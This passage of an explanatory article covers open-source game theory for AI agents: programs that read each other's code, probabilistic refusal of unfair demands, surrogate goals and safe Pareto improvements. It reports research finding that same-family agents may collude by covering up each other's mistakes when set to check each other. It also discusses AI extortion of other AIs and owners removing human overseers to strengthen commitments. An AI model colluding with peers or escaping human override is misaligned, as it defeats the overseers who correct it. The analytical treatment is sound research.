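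Tennenholtz's example, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, the game looks like this:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program makes the opponent's CliqueBot defect, and so gets at most 1. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

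CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy makes both defect. A more robust program is DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. No program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

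Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This result is less obvious because each is searching for a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof. One can prove from the code that if the statement "both programs cooperate" has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that a short enough proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

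*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) formalizes the theory of such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Some of the results still depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

Programs that read each other can settle on unequal terms. Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability 2/3 if Column's program is certain to cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Column's program cooperates with this exact program and defects against any other. Row averages 3.67 and Column averages 2. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because any attempt to get more would make the other program defect. As in the folk theorem, many unequal divisions can be equilibria, but here the players need only one round.

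### Proving which program will act

Language models can already read strategies in code fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent that misreads one program in eight can't safely rely on its reading when the stakes are high.

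A bigger problem is proving that the program on display is the one that will act. If two robots show each other their code and then each press a button, the code can't prove that the other robot's arm will obey it. An owner could show a cooperative program and run a different one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this problem because their own software ran the programs the models submitted.

A language model's behaviour comes from a huge number of weights that nobody can read like ordinary code. Hammond and colleagues note that programs that read each other's code have yet to find practical applications. They also mention cryptographic techniques that could prove that a particular model had carried out a computation, which would help establish which model produced an answer. But a threat is a claim about what a system would do if the other side refused, and a record of past answers can't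 show whether that claim is true.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

One proposed defence against unfair demands is to refuse them just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two systems are dividing 10 and the responder considers 5 each fair. If the proposer demands 6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer's average is then slightly below 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it does better by offering an equal split.

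| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts slightly less than | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 83% | Just under 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | Just under 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | Just under 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | Just under 5 | 0.56 |

Refusing every unfair offer would also discourage greed, but two systems with different ideas of fairness would then never reach a deal. With this rule, a proposer who thinks 6 is fair still gets a deal about five times in six. The rule also removes the advantage of committing first, because the responder refuses just as often whether or not the proposer has committed.

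The more a failed deal hurts the proposer, the less often the responder has to refuse to make an unfair demand unprofitable. In Clifton's game of Chicken, a driver who has committed to driving on gets 1 if the other swerves and loses 10 in a crash. If the fair result is 0 each, the other driver can make the commitment unprofitable by refusing to swerve slightly more than once in 11 times. If the committed driver lost 1,000 in a crash, slightly more than once in 1,001 times would be enough.

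The rule works only if the other side expects it. If a system has already locked in its demand because it expected everyone to give in, refusals can't change the demand and only destroy value. The responder must also know how much the proposer gains. If a share of 6 is secretly worth 8 to the proposer, accepting it five times in six still gives the proposer 6.67 on average, so the proposer benefits from making the unfair demand.

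The rule is itself a commitment, because refusing a final offer always leaves the responder worse off than accepting it. The proposer has to believe that the responder will follow the rule, so the responder again has to prove its commitment. A one-in-11 chance of failure may be acceptable in a price negotiation, but not if failure means war.

### Making conflict cheaper

Another approach is to make failed talks less harmful, even if talks fail as often as before. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld, who worked at the Center at the time.

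Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 100 from the fighting, so war leaves each with −50 on average. Clifton describes an alternative in which they agree on the odds, perhaps by using a simulator both trust, and hold a lottery for the territory with those odds. Each then gets 50 on average without fighting.

Because a lottery is much less frightening than a war, a country that would have accepted 20 to avoid fighting has no reason to accept less than 50 if the alternative is the lottery. So the countries also have to commit to bargaining as if failure meant real war.

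DiGiovanni discusses two ways to define this condition. Participation independence means that a party makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. A party can satisfy it and still become bolder. For example, it might demand 60% in either case because it expects the other side to join, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side wouldn't. Foreknowledge independence also rules this out. DiGiovanni leaves open which of the two conditions a scheme needs.

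In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both adopt a renegotiation program, they keep these demands, but after the talks fail they agree not to use the device. This prevents the worst outcome, though they still fight for control.

A surrogate goal redirects threats to something harmless. Suppose one AI system manages a hospital's records and another threatens to delete them unless the hospital pays. The hospital's system could adopt the goal of protecting a meaningless file and give in to threats against the file as often as to threats against the records. If the file is slightly easier to delete, the extortionist is better off threatening the file. If the hospital then refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, no patient is harmed. The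 hospital still pays as often as before, and the scheme works only if the extortionist believes the hospital's system has the new goal.

Each side also has to want to join. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé and colleagues, explains a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues. Under certain assumptions, each agent has its own reasons to adopt a renegotiation program, and if all agents do, each does at least as well as if it had accepted the worst deal available to it. In the territorial dispute, the worst deal is to give up everything, so each country would get at least 0 from a failed negotiation instead of −50, but not necessarily the 50 it would get from the lottery.

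The guarantee is low because a generous one would encourage extreme demands. If a country promised its opponent 50 whenever talks failed, the opponent could make such demands without risk. It has much less reason to make them if the fallback is no better for it than total surrender.

The proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time, know each other's payoffs and can verify each other's programs perfectly, including how each program would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. It also assumes, roughly, that an agent doesn't expect others to bargain harder just because it has joined. In the agenda, DiGiovanni lists several of these assumptions as open problems and says that one of the published algorithms needs changing because it is open to exploitation.

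DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that early systems or their developers will rule them out by mistake. For instance, a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human was available to approve. DiGiovanni also says current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these schemes.

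### How much this might matter

Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems could extort other AI systems, for example by hacking them to limit their resources. They think such threats could become easier to make and more common if attackers improve faster than defenders. They describe this as a future risk, give no actual case, and note that agents able to make strong commitments are not yet widespread.

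Copies of the same model might avoid some conflicts. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, if two agents make the same choice with probability m, cooperating earns 3m on average and defecting earns 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither agent's choice causes the other's.

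Similarity between agents doesn't guarantee a fair deal. If two copies of a model each expect the other to yield, both will make incompatible demands, such as 60% of the gain each. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated in Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer got nearly all of the gain. Copies can also have different owners, instructions and fallback options.

Duclaux and colleagues studied agents that have only partial information about each other, such as knowing that they come from the same model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other. This can be dangerous if the agents are supposed to check each other's work, because they may cooperate by covering up each other's mistakes.

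A commitment is also weaker when people can step in and override it, though a threat may still work if the possible harm is large, because it then doesn't need to be very credible. Suppose a driver in Clifton's game of Chicken faces an AI that has committed to driving on, but its overseer might make it swerve at the last moment. The driver loses 1 by swerving. By driving on, the driver gains 1 if the overseer steps in and loses 10 otherwise. Driving on is therefore better only if the chance that the overseer steps in is above 9/11, or about 82%.

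Owners may still want to remove the overseer to strengthen the commitment. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated.

Human supervision doesn't always prevent an automated system's mistakes. During the Iraq War in 2003, the operators of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it. They trusted the system, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.
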